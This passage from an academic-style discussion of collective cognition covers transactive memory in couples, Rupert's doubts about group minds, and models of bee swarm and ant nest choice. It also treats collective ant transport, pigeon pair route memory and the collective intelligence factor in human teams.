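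Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition, and it usually occurs when strangers recall a list together. *Features of Successful and Unsuccessful Collaborative Memory Conversations in Long‐Married Couples* contrasts it with the benefits that Wegner's theory predicts for intimate groups, and notes that the results for those groups vary. A common explanation for the inhibition is that each person retrieves the words in their own order, and hearing somebody else's words disrupts that order. Similarly, showing someone working alone part of a list often makes them worse at recalling the rest.

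The comparison doesn't show that groups have memories over and above those of their members. People remembering together recall less than we would predict by adding up what each could remember alone. We can explain this loss by what each person heard and how it affected their own recall, without supposing that the group has a store of its own.

The pooled score is not always a fair standard, though. In ordinary life, people don't recall things separately and then combine their lists. Pooling also keeps everyone's mistakes, whereas people who are talking can correct each other. Most importantly, the people in these experiments have usually studied the same material, so a directory of who knows what is of little use to them. If only Martin knows the password, Rosa and Ines will do much better by talking to him than by combining their own lists. A group could therefore suffer from collaborative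 inhibition while benefiting from transactive memory.

The scores for Wegner's couples were also pooled. The 31.40 items came from two people writing alone, so the result does not show that talking helps. The couples might have recalled fewer items together.

*Reaping what they sow* provides better evidence that conversation can help. It describes experiments on 20 long-married older couples and 20 young ones. The older couples gave more relevant details of past events when they remembered together than when they remembered alone, and they didn't wander off the subject any more often. The young couples gave plenty of detail either way and did not benefit from being together. Couples may take decades to build a good system for prompting each other, or people whose memories are getting worse may have more to gain from a prompt. This comparison can't separate the two explanations because the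 older couples differed from the young ones in both age and years together.

### Whether "memory" means the same thing twice

Even if couples and teams store and retrieve information together, this may not be the same kind of process as memory in one person. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert (2019) asks whether group and individual states belong to the same natural kind, meaning a category that a successful science uses to explain things. He compares the problem to the word "jade", which people use for two different minerals. Psychologists have documented a great many quirks of human memory, and he thinks it very unlikely that groups will share them.

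Interference is a good example of such a quirk. Suppose a woman learns that her dentist is at 14 Mill Road, and later he moves to 41 Hill Road. The old address may well get in the way when she tries to remember the new one. If she had learned only the old address and her husband only the new one, they would disagree, but neither would be confused. A group can therefore avoid interference where a single person would suffer from it.

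Wegner and colleagues looked for a kind of interference in couples. When someone has already organised material in memory, a new scheme for organising it tends to disrupt their recall. Wegner and colleagues reasoned that if a new scheme disrupted a couple's recall, the couple must have been organised too. They found the disruption in what each person could recall alone. This looks more like interference in two individual memories than a further effect in a memory belonging to the pair.

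Rupert does not require every quirk to match. He proposes that we start with a model that works for a clear case and see whether modest changes make it work for the new one. For example, a pendulum making small swings without friction obeys

x″ + ω²x = 0,

where x is its displacement, x″ is its acceleration and ω determines how fast it swings. If we add a term for friction and another for an outside push, we get

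x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = F(t),

which works for many other things that vibrate. The original terms are still doing much of the explaining, so it makes sense to treat all these things as one kind, called harmonic oscillators. For couples, we might take a good model of one person's recall, add the time and mistakes involved in asking somebody else, and see whether it predicts what couples remember and forget. If we had to replace most of the model to make it fit, the shared word would be misleading.

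Rupert also argues that a mind can deal with many different kinds of task, whereas most groups are specialists. A basketball team plays basketball and does little else as a team. Couples are a better case than most. In Wegner's sample, 97 per cent had watched television together, 84 per cent had cooked together and 72 per cent had been on holiday together. But Rupert would point out that each partner is still more flexible than the couple, while a person as a whole is more flexible than any specialised part of their brain. (He has a separate objection, that group mental states make explanations needlessly complicated, which matters more for courts and companies.)

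### Fine and coarse kinds

Functionalists can reply that Rupert is asking for the wrong amount of detail. Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, discusses this reply for notebooks like Otto's, but much of the argument applies to groups too. Rupert had posed a dilemma for defenders of extended memory. If they define memory finely, they have to include effects such as the generation effect, in which people remember a pair of words better after making up their own link between them. A notebook in which somebody else has written the links would not show this effect. If they define memory coarsely, as storing information and retrieving what the situation calls for, the notebook may qualify, but Rupert doubts that so broad a category explains anything. He compares it to "Bell Labs research", a label for inventions that may have nothing in common except where they were made.

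The functionalist's best example is a person whose memory works normally except that it doesn't show the generation effect. Psychologists would surely not deny that this person has a memory. Many functionalists also attribute memory to an imaginary Martian who learns and forgets at different rates from ours. If neither has to match ordinary human memory in these details, it seems unfair to require a couple to.

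Rupert is willing to deny that the Martian has memories in the scientific sense, if our models of human memory can't be adapted to fit it. The reply also risks counting too much as part of the mind. The philosopher Mark Sprevak imagines an unused program on somebody's computer that can calculate dates in the Mayan calendar. If the same program were inside a Martian's head, he argues, functionalists would have to count it as part of the Martian's mind. By the parity principle, the program on the computer would then be part of its owner's mind. Wheeler answers that the program would not count in either place, because it is not connected with the rest of what the person or the Martian thinks and does. Such a connection is a sensible requirement for groups too. A wife whose husband relies on her every day for names and dates meets it much better than a stranger who happens to know the answer.

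Wheeler also thinks that some categories escape Rupert's dilemma altogether. His example is a system that manipulates symbols according to rules for combining them, such as a person doing mathematics with written symbols. Psychologists already use this category to explain reasoning, and parts of such a system can be outside the head. The category may fit the plotter at his chart, but it is less useful for transactive memory. A couple trying to remember the name of a hotel are using language, but Wegner's theory doesn't require them to find the name by applying rules to symbols.

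The fine-grained version of the same-kind claim therefore has little support, because nobody has shown that couples or teams have the detailed pattern of human memory, except where they get it from their members. The coarse version still holds, because a couple and a person can both store information, retrieve what they need, and be guided by some sense of what they know before they find it. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue knows that they know it, and Rosa knows that the choir has an answer about money when she goes to Martin. This excludes the whiteboard, which stores facts but cannot find the relevant one.

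Some philosophers claim more. *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) treats transactive memory as an emergent group memory. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* starts from assumptions that an individualist should accept and still concludes that some groups work as distributed memory systems. It finds little reason, however, to think that using the internet extends a person's mind. Organisation does matter. If we replaced Martin with a stranger who knew the same 30 facts, the choir would remember less well until Rosa and Ines found out what the stranger knew. But Rosa's directory is part of her own memory, and the choir can use it only because she can remember things. As far as anyone knows, the parts of her brain do not work by remembering what the other parts know.

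## Decisions and memory in bee swarms, ant teams and pigeon pairs

When people remember or decide things together, an individualist can usually explain the result by what the members understand. Rosa asks Martin about money because she knows he deals with it, and the sailors know what their bearings are for. Insect groups are harder to explain this way. A bee that has inspected one hollow tree very likely doesn't know that her swarm is choosing between that tree and five others, yet the swarm usually picks well.

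### How a swarm chooses a nest

In spring, a honeybee colony may reproduce by splitting in two. The queen leaves with thousands of bees, and several hundred scouts search for a new home. A scout that finds a promising hole returns and performs a waggle dance. The direction of the dance indicates where the site is, and a longer dance indicates a better site. Other scouts inspect the site and dance for it too if they like it. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most of the bees never visit any site and most of the scouts visit only one, but swarms still reliably agree on the best site.

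A scout committed to one site may also give a stop signal to a bee dancing for another. In bees that dance about food, a single signal causes a short pause and only occasionally ends the dance, but the signals add up, as *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains. A scout that receives several gives up her site and becomes uncommitted. The swarm has decided when a fixed share of all the scouts, called a quorum, is committed to one site.

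Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, describe this process with one equation for each site. With two sites, let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of scouts committed to each, and let u be the share still uncommitted, so that the three add up to 1. The share committed to the first site changes at the rate

dx₁/dt = γ₁u − α₁x₁ + ρ₁ux₁ − β₂x₁x₂.

The first term represents discovery, in which uncommitted scouts find the site by themselves at rate γ₁. The second represents abandonment, in which committed scouts lose interest at rate α₁. The third represents recruitment, which depends on both u and x₁ because a dancer has to meet an uncommitted bee. The last represents cross-inhibition, in which scouts for the second site give stop signals to scouts for the first. The equation for the second site is the same with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped. A better site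 has higher rates of discovery and recruitment and a lower rate of abandonment.

Suppose the two sites are equally good, with γ = ρ = 2 and α = 0.5 for both, and that the quorum is 60 per cent. If stop signals are weak (β = 1), the model settles with 43 per cent of the scouts committed to each site and 14 per cent uncommitted, so neither site reaches the quorum and the swarm is deadlocked. If stop signals are strong (β = 8), chance determines which site wins, and the model settles with about 65 per cent of the scouts committed to that site, 10 per cent to the other and 25 per cent uncommitted.

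It may seem odd that stop signals can break a tie, because they remove scouts from both sites at the same rate, βx₁x₂. If we subtract one site's equation from the other's, the stop signals cancel out. The gap between the sites, g = x₁ − x₂, changes at the rate

dg/dt = (ρu − α)g.

So a small lead grows if ρu is greater than α and shrinks if ρu is less than α. Stop signals return dancers to the uncommitted pool, which makes u larger, and the site with more dancers then recruits more of that pool. In the example with weak signals, ρu is 0.28 at the even split, below the α of 0.5, so a lead of two percentage points would halve in about three units of time. With strong signals, the even split leaves 37 per cent uncommitted, which raises ρu to 0.73, and the same lead would double in about three units of time.

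The model can also make a swarm choosier when its options are poor. Let v be the quality of two equal sites, with γ = ρ = v and α = 1/v. (The example above had v = 2.) The tie is about to break when ρu = α, so u = 1/v², and the remaining scouts are split evenly between the sites. At that point recruitment exactly replaces the scouts who lose interest, so discovery has to replace those who are stopped, which means that vu = βx². Solving for β gives the critical strength of stop signalling,

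β* = 4v³/(v² − 1)².

This threshold is about 3.6 for sites of quality 2 and 1.7 for sites of quality 3. A swarm with β = 2.5 would therefore wait for a better site if it had found two of quality 2, but would pick one at random if both were of quality 3.

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, simulated a swarm choosing between two equally poor sites. The swarm stayed deadlocked until a third, better site turned up, and then chose that one. This agrees with experiments in which swarms chose one good site over four mediocre ones. If nothing better turns up, the bees can't wait forever, because they live on the honey they brought and don't forage until they have a home. Pais and colleagues suggest that the swarm could end the deadlock by gradually increasing its stop signals.

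### The same equations in a brain

Neuroscientists use similar models of simple choices, such as judging whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In an accumulator model, one population of neurons gathers evidence for "left" and another for "right". Each population's activity leaks away over time and inhibits the other's, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. In a swarm, the share of scouts committed to a site corresponds to a population's activity. Abandonment corresponds to the leak, stop signals to inhibition, and the quorum to the threshold.

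The best-known model of this family, the drift-diffusion model, needs only one variable. Let y be the evidence for "left" minus the evidence for "right". It changes by

dy = A dt + c dW,

where A is the average strength of the evidence, dW is random noise and c is the amount of noise. The decision comes when y reaches an upper or lower limit. This procedure makes the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy, and it fits people's errors and reaction times well. Pais and colleagues show that the bee model also comes down to roughly one variable, because the uncommitted share settles quickly and the contest between the sites then plays out slowly.

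The match is not exact. Pais and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy in the bee model, but not the optimal one. The models also differ when the options are equal. In the drift-diffusion model, A is then zero and y varies randomly until it reaches a limit, regardless of the options' quality. The bee model can stay deadlocked if both options are bad.

When two systems obey the same equations, any result that follows from the equations alone holds for both, so a theorem about neurons can yield a prediction about bees. Pais and colleagues report that the parallel with brains helped biologists find out how swarms decide.

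Shared equations don't prove that the swarm thinks. The equation for x₁ contains only totals, and very different individuals can produce the same totals. A bee, unlike a neuron, flies to a tree and judges it. Pais and colleagues also suggest that their model may describe regulatory circuits inside single cells. If it does, then either those circuits have minds too or having a mind takes more than obeying the equations. In Marr's terms, the brain and the swarm may share some of their algorithm, at a fairly coarse level of detail.

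It is also uncertain how closely real swarms follow the equations. Reina and colleagues ran simulations, mostly of 500 bees, to see whether the model obeys three laws that psychologists have found in human judgment. Under the first, Weber's law, the smallest difference we can detect is a fixed proportion of what we are judging. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need a difference of about four grams at 200. The simulated swarms followed this law when judging nest quality. They also followed the second law, deciding faster when the sites were better, as people do with stronger stimuli. They followed the third law, on how choices slow down as the number of options grows, less closely. In the classic experiments, people's reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of options, but the simulated swarms' times rose exponentially.

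Reina and colleagues say these are predictions about bees, not observations. They know of one earlier study that looked for Weber's law in insect colonies, and it did not find the law in rock ants. They suggest that rock ants may be under less pressure to decide well the first time, because a colony that has split between two nests can reunite later in the better one.

### Choosing without comparing

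A swarm's choice still depends on some competence in its members. *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, by the philosopher Georg Theiner, compares bees with golden shiners, a small schooling fish. Shiners prefer the shade, but a single shiner can't tell which way the light is fading and does only slightly better than chance at staying in the dark. Each fish swims more slowly in the dark and keeps close to its neighbours, so when a few reach a dark patch, the rest of the shoal swings round into the shade after them. The shoal thus follows a light gradient that no single fish can detect. Each scout bee, in contrast, can judge a nest site herself, and the swarm does well mainly because the scouts' errors tend to cancel out.

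Even so, the swarm seems to compare the sites, though its members don't. Biologists have studied this most closely in *Temnothorax* ants, which prefer dark nests with small entrances. A scout leads her nestmates to a site one at a time, and waits longer before doing so if the site is poor. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes how, once enough ants have gathered there, they start carrying the others, which is faster than leading them.

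Animals that compare options sometimes choose irrationally. Suppose an ant is choosing between a dark nest with a wide entrance and a lighter nest with a narrow one, and then finds a third nest that is as dark as the first but has an even wider entrance. The wider entrance makes the third nest worse than the first, and nothing else makes it better, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. But it may make the first nest look good by comparison, and an animal that had preferred the lighter nest may switch to the first.

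Takao Sasaki, Stephen Pratt and their colleagues tested colonies and lone ants. The lone ants were prone to this kind of mistake, and also chose worse when they had many nests to consider. Colonies seem to be immune to both problems, according to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*. Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues also found that colonies did better than lone ants when two nests were almost equally good, but worse when the difference was large. Recruitment magnifies small differences, which helps when the choice is difficult. It can also magnify an early lead that the worse nest got by luck, a problem that a lone ant facing an easy choice doesn't have.

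Colonies may avoid the irrational choices because their ants don't need to compare nests. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) used mathematical models and simulations to show that a simple rule could explain the colony's behaviour. Each scout recruits for a nest if it is good enough for her, and otherwise keeps looking.

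Suppose the thresholds of 100 scouts are spread evenly from 1 to 100. A nest of quality 70 will satisfy 70 of them and a nest of quality 60 will satisfy 60, so the better nest gets more support although no scout has compared the two. Adding a nest of quality 40 doesn't change the support for the other two, because each ant judges each nest separately. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, report that another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, works this way. They compare the ants to neurons, which also give only a yes or no.

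The comparison between nests is therefore a real feature of the colony. Saying that the colony prefers the first nest to the second describes how support is distributed among the ants, which we couldn't learn from any one of them. But the ants' rules completely explain the preference, so we don't need to credit the colony with a further act of judging.

The result also counts against the same-kind claim, at least for the fine-grained kinds Rupert has in mind. Susceptibility to decoys is one of the quirks by which we recognise how individual animals choose, and the colony lacks it. Rock ant colonies don't seem to follow Weber's law either. These colonies make good choices partly because they choose differently from an individual.

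### Ants, people and a T-shaped load

A group's abilities are usually hard to compare with an individual's because the two face different problems; a neuron and a brain, for example, can't be given the same puzzle. But ants and people both carry things, alone and in groups, so Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave them the same load-moving puzzle at different sizes. The ants and people had to move a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious first move, pushing the long end through the slit, doesn't work.

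The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about three millimetres long. They tried to take the T home because they mistook it for food, and they worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. Some of the groups were free to talk. Others could not speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). These silent groups could hold the T only by handles that measured how hard each person pulled, so they had to communicate through the load, much as the ants did.

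Very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always solved it eventually, according to Marco Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the article at length. Giancotti also gives rough figures for how often people solved it in fewer than 13 attempts.

| | Solved in fewer than 13 attempts |
|---|---|
| One person | about 60% |
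| Group, talking allowed | about 75% |
| Group, no talking or gestures | about 17% |

Groups of people did much worse when they could not talk. Talking groups did slightly better than single people on this measure, but they spent a long time discussing what to do. *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, the researchers' own summary from the Weizmann Institute, reports that a talking group performed about as well as its average member and no better than its best one.

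People did better than ants on average, although some news reports said the ants had outsmarted them. Only the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. But adding members helped the ants much more than it helped people.

The force meters showed that in the silent groups, a few people started to pull, the T moved in the direction most of them favoured, and everyone else quickly joined in. The groups therefore kept trying the most obvious move, which is a mistake in this puzzle. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who can't discuss a plan may drop their own idea in favour of the one they expect others to choose. Poor visibility may also have contributed, since someone holding one corner of a large T can't see much of the maze.

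### What the ants' memory consists of

Dreyer and colleagues say that large groups of ants have a collective short-term memory, which can be described quite precisely. When an ant takes hold of the load, she pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. After that, she tends to pull in whatever direction the load is already moving where she holds it. In a large group, most of the ants are doing this, which keeps the load moving in the same direction, and a few newcomers pulling in a different direction can't easily change its course. When the load hits a wall, it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening.

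The memory is the agreement among the ants' pulls. It resembles momentum, but a load of this size would stop almost at once if the ants stopped pulling. The Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others, is a closer analogy. If enough atoms line up, the magnet keeps its direction even though each atom responds only to the current forces on it.

In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues (2025) fixed a load to a pivoted rod, so that ants could only swing it back and forth, and used a robot to push it with about the force of a few ants. With two to four ants, the load jerked about as they pulled against each other, while groups of 30 or more moved it in long, steady swings. Over 577 trials, larger groups needed a stronger or longer push before they changed direction. A push had the greatest lasting effect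 on groups near the transition between the two kinds of movement, at around ten ants. A group that holds its direction better is also harder to correct, so more of this kind of memory isn't always an advantage.

Persistence alone would leave a load stuck in a dead end, but individual ants can redirect it. *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues, 2020) describes groups of ants carrying a ring through a maze of scattered cubes. Unladen ants could walk through gaps that were too narrow for the ring. When the ring got stuck, these ants spread out to about ten centimetres around it, and any that then took hold could steer the group in a new direction. A simulated ring that bounced off nearby cubes at random did much worse than the ants, but it did almost as well as them when the simulation could detect ways round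 obstacles within ten centimetres. The group can find routes beyond the load's immediate surroundings because ants that have recently been elsewhere come and pull on it.

It is harder to say whether the ants as a group have a goal. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, found that some ants remove small stones from the path of a load before it arrives. In their experiments, ants cleared 259 beads from around a large piece of food in four trials, but only 12 from around a pile of crumbs in six. Clearing is useful because beads seriously obstruct a large load. The median time for a large load to pass through a short corridor was about 13 seconds when the corridor was empty and about three minutes when it was full of beads. Crumbs took one second in the empty corridor and two seconds in the full one.

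The ants that clear the path respond to fresh scent marks left by other ants and don't need to know about the food. They will clear beads near these marks even if there is no food there. Fonio and colleagues conclude that no single ant represents the goal and that the goal-directedness emerges in the group.

We can test this against a description of the members, as with Dennett's lectern. The prediction that the colony will clear a path because it wants to bring a large load home fails when there are marks but no load, while the prediction that ants clear beads near fresh marks holds with or without a load. A defender of group agency could answer that the marks are the colony's evidence of a load, so a colony that clears a path for nothing is acting on a false belief, as people often do. But this keeps the prediction only by giving the colony whatever belief the ants' rule requires. The goal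 is better at explaining why the rule exists than at predicting what the ants will do. Ants that followed the rule presumably got more food home, though natural selection can favour a useful rule without any ant or colony wanting the result. These experiments give no evidence about whether there is anything it is like to be a colony.

### What a pair of pigeons remembers

Homing pigeons learn their own routes home and keep to them, so researchers can measure how well they remember. In *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information*, Morford, Lewin and colleagues (2026) trained 14 pairs near Oxford. They released each pair 14 times from each of two sites, seven or eight kilometres from home. They also released the birds alone three times towards the end of training, and tracked the last few flights of both kinds by GPS.

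At one site, the birds then had an eight-week break. At the other, they flew together nine more times over three weeks, then had a break of about five weeks. Finally, each bird flew home once more from each site, either with its partner or alone. Morford and colleagues measured how far the new track was, on average, from the nearest point on the pair's earlier routes.

After eight weeks, pigeon pairs flew significantly closer to their old routes than single birds did (p = 0.009). There had been no significant difference at the end of training, so the advantage seems to have arisen during the break. At the other site, which had extra training and a shorter break, pairs and single birds did equally well. We can't tell whether the training or the length of the break explains the different result.

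Although the pairs remembered their routes better, Morford and colleagues found no significant difference in efficiency between pairs and single birds (p = 0.34), measuring efficiency as the straight-line distance divided by the distance flown. They point out that eight weeks had not been long enough to make the birds' routes noticeably less efficient, and they predict that pairs would do better after a longer break. That may be right, but nobody has tested it. An old route may also be roundabout, and a pair that remembers it well will repeat its detours.

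A pair of pigeons could remember a route better than a single bird in at least two ways. Suppose the route has ten landmarks. If one bird remembers eight and the other only four of the same eight, the pair can do well if the second bird follows the first. If one remembers the first six and the other the last six, they can cover the whole route between them, which neither could do alone. Morford and colleagues call the second case a distributed memory, and favour it over leadership by the better bird.

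Telling these explanations apart requires comparing pairs with the better of two partners who have both flown alone. In the eight-week test, this was possible for only one pair. The pairs were closer to their old routes than that pair's better bird, significantly on one measure of distance and not quite significantly on the other. Morford and colleagues urge great caution about this result, which relies on a comparison with a single bird. Even the main result depends on four tracks from pairs and seven from single birds after the break, although the statistical model also includes many earlier flights.

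A third possibility is that both birds remember the whole route, but less exactly than before. If they compromise when they disagree, their errors will partly cancel out, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' account of flocks. The pair would then follow the old route more closely than either bird would alone, even though neither remembered a part that the other had forgotten.

The ant and pigeon studies both report a "collective memory", but the term refers to very different things. The ants' memory is a single direction, held for seconds or minutes in the way they pull. Ants keep joining and leaving, and the direction can persist after any one of them has gone. The pigeons remember routes for weeks, and those memories are in the birds' brains. If a stranger replaced one of the pigeons, the pair would lose whatever only that bird remembered.

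The ants have a better claim than the pigeon pairs to a memory that belongs to the group, because no ant needs to remember which way the load was going. But this memory has little in common with an individual animal's, because it can't hold a second direction or recover an earlier one once the load has turned. The pigeons certainly have memory of the familiar kind, but it belongs to the individual birds. To predict where a pair will fly, we would want to know what each bird remembers and how the two settle their disagreements. Once we know that, it isn't clear what attributing a memory to the pair would add.

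For the ants, the group description makes prediction easier. Anyone who knows how many ants are holding the load and how well their pulls agree can make a good guess at whether a push will turn it, without following 60 ants one by one. The simulations of individual ants give much the same result, as expected, because the agreement consists only of the ants and their pulls.

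## Intelligence tests for small teams

Rupert objected that a mind can deal with many kinds of task, whereas most groups specialise in one. Navigation teams, for example, fix a ship's position, and crazy ants carry food. But some human teams handle many kinds of task, and psychologists give teams something like an intelligence test to find out whether they differ in general ability, as individuals do.

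In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others. Intelligence tests for individuals rest on this pattern, which psychologists summarise with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. The collective intelligence factor, or *c*, is a similar summary for teams.

### Calculating a factor

Suppose five teams each solve some puzzles, type out a text together and plan a shopping trip. On each task, the best team gets 5 points and the worst gets 1.

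| Team | Puzzles | Typing | Shopping plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Teams that do well at one task tend to do well at the others, though no team is best at everything. The usual measure of this is a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Every pair of tasks in this table has a correlation of 0.5.

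Factor analysis looks for a single score for each team that accounts for as much as possible of the variation on all the tasks. Here the tasks are equally related to one another, so the totals in the last column do the job. In the simplest version of the method, if there are *k* tasks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first factor accounts for a share of the variation equal to

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

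With three tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the first factor accounts for two-thirds of the total variation. If the tasks were unrelated, it would still account for one-third, because the first factor always accounts for at least as much variation as a single task contributes.

A large first factor doesn't show that the teams have a single general ability. Suppose the puzzles require planning and checking, the typing requires checking and speed, and the shopping plan requires planning and speed. If these three skills are unrelated and count equally, any two tasks share one skill, and the correlation between them over many teams will again be 0.5. The first factor will still account for two-thirds of the variation, although the teams have only three separate skills and no general ability.

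### Forty groups playing checkers

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies with a total of 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text into a shared document. Finally, each group played checkers against a computer.

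The correlations between the five main tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.50 and averaged 0.28. The highest was between the puzzles and the typing, which don't look much alike. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation and the second for 18 per cent. By the formula above, five tasks with equal correlations of 0.28 would give a first factor of 42 per cent, and five unrelated tasks would give 20. In intelligence tests for individuals, the first factor usually accounts for between 30 and 50 per cent.

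A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with its performance at checkers. The average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. The final task was to design buildings with limited materials. Among 63 people who did this alone, the correlation between intelligence and performance was 0.33. For groups, the correlation between performance and the members' average intelligence was again 0.18 and not significant. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* gives the correlation with *c* as 0.28, so the gap between the two group correlations was smaller than for checkers.

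Woolley and colleagues also found that groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and a lower *c* if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, in a subset of groups whose members wore badges that recorded their speech). Groups with more women also scored higher, mainly because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

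*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports that the eyes test predicts *c* just as well in groups that communicate only by text. The test must therefore measure something broader than reading faces, perhaps a general skill at working out what others are thinking. However, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence* notes that scores often bunch near the maximum, which makes it hard to distinguish between healthy adults.

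Woolley and colleagues describe *c* as a property of the group itself, not just of the individuals in it. It does seem to predict something that a description of the members misses, but their description consisted only of intelligence test scores. It left out how well each person listened, shared out work or noticed that somebody was stuck. The factor also had an advantage because it was measured by watching the same people work together a few hours earlier. A string quartet's last concert will probably predict its next one better than the players' average exam marks, even if everything that matters about the quartet is a fact about its players and how they respond to one another. A stricter test would move people between teams and measure how much of *c* moves with them.

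### What the better teams do

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted how groups did on tasks outside the test. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation, almost the same as in the 2010 study.

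How the members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skills and then the group's composition. Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, says this process was more than twice as important as individual skill. She divides it into three parts: how much effort members put in, how well they choose a strategy, and how consistently they give each job to the person best at it.

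An online platform that administers the tests records what each member does, and researchers calculate the measures of process from these records. This is more objective than asking members whether they worked well together. But the records come from the same tasks as the scores, so some of the connection between process and scores is almost automatic. For example, a team that types more words will appear to work harder and will also score higher at typing.

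Experiments that change how a team works give better evidence of causes. Woolley describes one in which software showed team members how much effort each was making compared with the others. This raised the teams' collective intelligence, especially in teams with less conscientious members. In another, bots asked teams whether they were using what they knew about each member's skills, which led the teams to use that knowledge more.

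### Memory, attention and reasoning in a typing test

Woolley and her former student Pranav Gupta explain these findings by extending Wegner's idea of transactive memory. *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence* (Gupta, 2022) adds transactive systems for attention and reasoning, and proposes that a team's collective intelligence develops from all three systems as they adapt to one another.

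Suppose Asha, Ben and Carol have five minutes to copy a 600-word text into a shared document. Asha types 60 words a minute, Ben 40 and Carol 20. If they divide the text equally, Asha and Ben finish their 200 words but Carol types only 100 of hers, so the team produces 500. If they know each other's speeds and divide the text into parts of 300, 200 and 100 words, they produce all 600. The extra 100 words come from the memory system, which researchers measure by how closely each person's share of the work matches their skill.

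Now suppose they agree on these shares, but Ben starts in the wrong place and retypes 200 words of Asha's part. The team produces only 400 different words, although everyone is typing at full speed. In this model, Ben's mistake is a failure of collective attention. A team has good collective attention to the extent that its members work on the right parts of a task at the right time, without leaving gaps, repeating each other or overloading one person while another has nothing to do. In the records, this is visible in the team's strategy: what it does first, what it divides up and what everyone does together. Researchers have also looked for signs of it in how people behave towards each other. Woolley reports that pairs whose facial expressions were more closely synchronised had higher collective intelligence.

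Finally, suppose Ben starts in the right place but loses interest after three minutes. He leaves 80 words untyped, and the team produces 520. This is a failure of the reasoning system, which keeps members committed to shared goals. Researchers measure this system by how much effort members make and how steadily they make it.

These definitions make the three systems easy to study but weaken the comparison with one person's mind. Someone who stops typing because he is bored has not reasoned badly in the ordinary sense. The word "attention" fits better, since both a person and a team have to decide what to work on next. But three people can each read a different paragraph at the same time without any loss, while one person who tries to read all three at once will understand very little. In Rupert's terms, the model compares teams with individuals only at a coarse level.

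The measures are also indirect. A team that happens to give the longest part to its fastest typist will score well on memory even if nobody knew who was fastest. Researchers can rule this out by asking the members what they know about each other, or by checking whether the team repeats the arrangement on other tasks.

### One factor or three

If the model is right, scores on a varied set of tasks might show three factors as well as a general one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) report strong support for this in their November preprint, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*. In their analysis, three factors representing memory, attention and reasoning explained the data better than other plausible arrangements, especially in established groups. The result for established groups is encouraging because shared habits take time to develop, whereas members bring their individual abilities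 on the first day.

The preprint uses 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, the same numbers that Riedl and colleagues reported in 2021. Two of its three authors also worked on the earlier article. It is therefore very probably a new analysis of the same data and should not count as independent confirmation.

Kommol and colleagues use a hierarchical model, in which a general factor connects the three narrower ones. With only three narrower factors, a general factor is very easy to fit, because it has three adjustable numbers, called loadings, to reproduce the three correlations between them. If the correlations were all 0.5, for example, loadings of about 0.71 would reproduce them exactly, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. A good fit would therefore be evidence that the tasks fall into three clusters, but not that a single ability lies behind the clusters.

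Other researchers have found different clusters. Graf, Gimpel and Barlow pooled 13 studies with 745 teams in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams* (2019) and also found three factors, but these were generating ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups in *High-performing teams* (2024) and preferred two factors, which resembled a standard division of individual intelligence into solving unfamiliar problems and using acquired knowledge. With only 29 groups, their result is not decisive. Still, if the factors were three systems that every team has, analyses of different tests would probably agree on them more closely.

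### Whether there is a general factor at all

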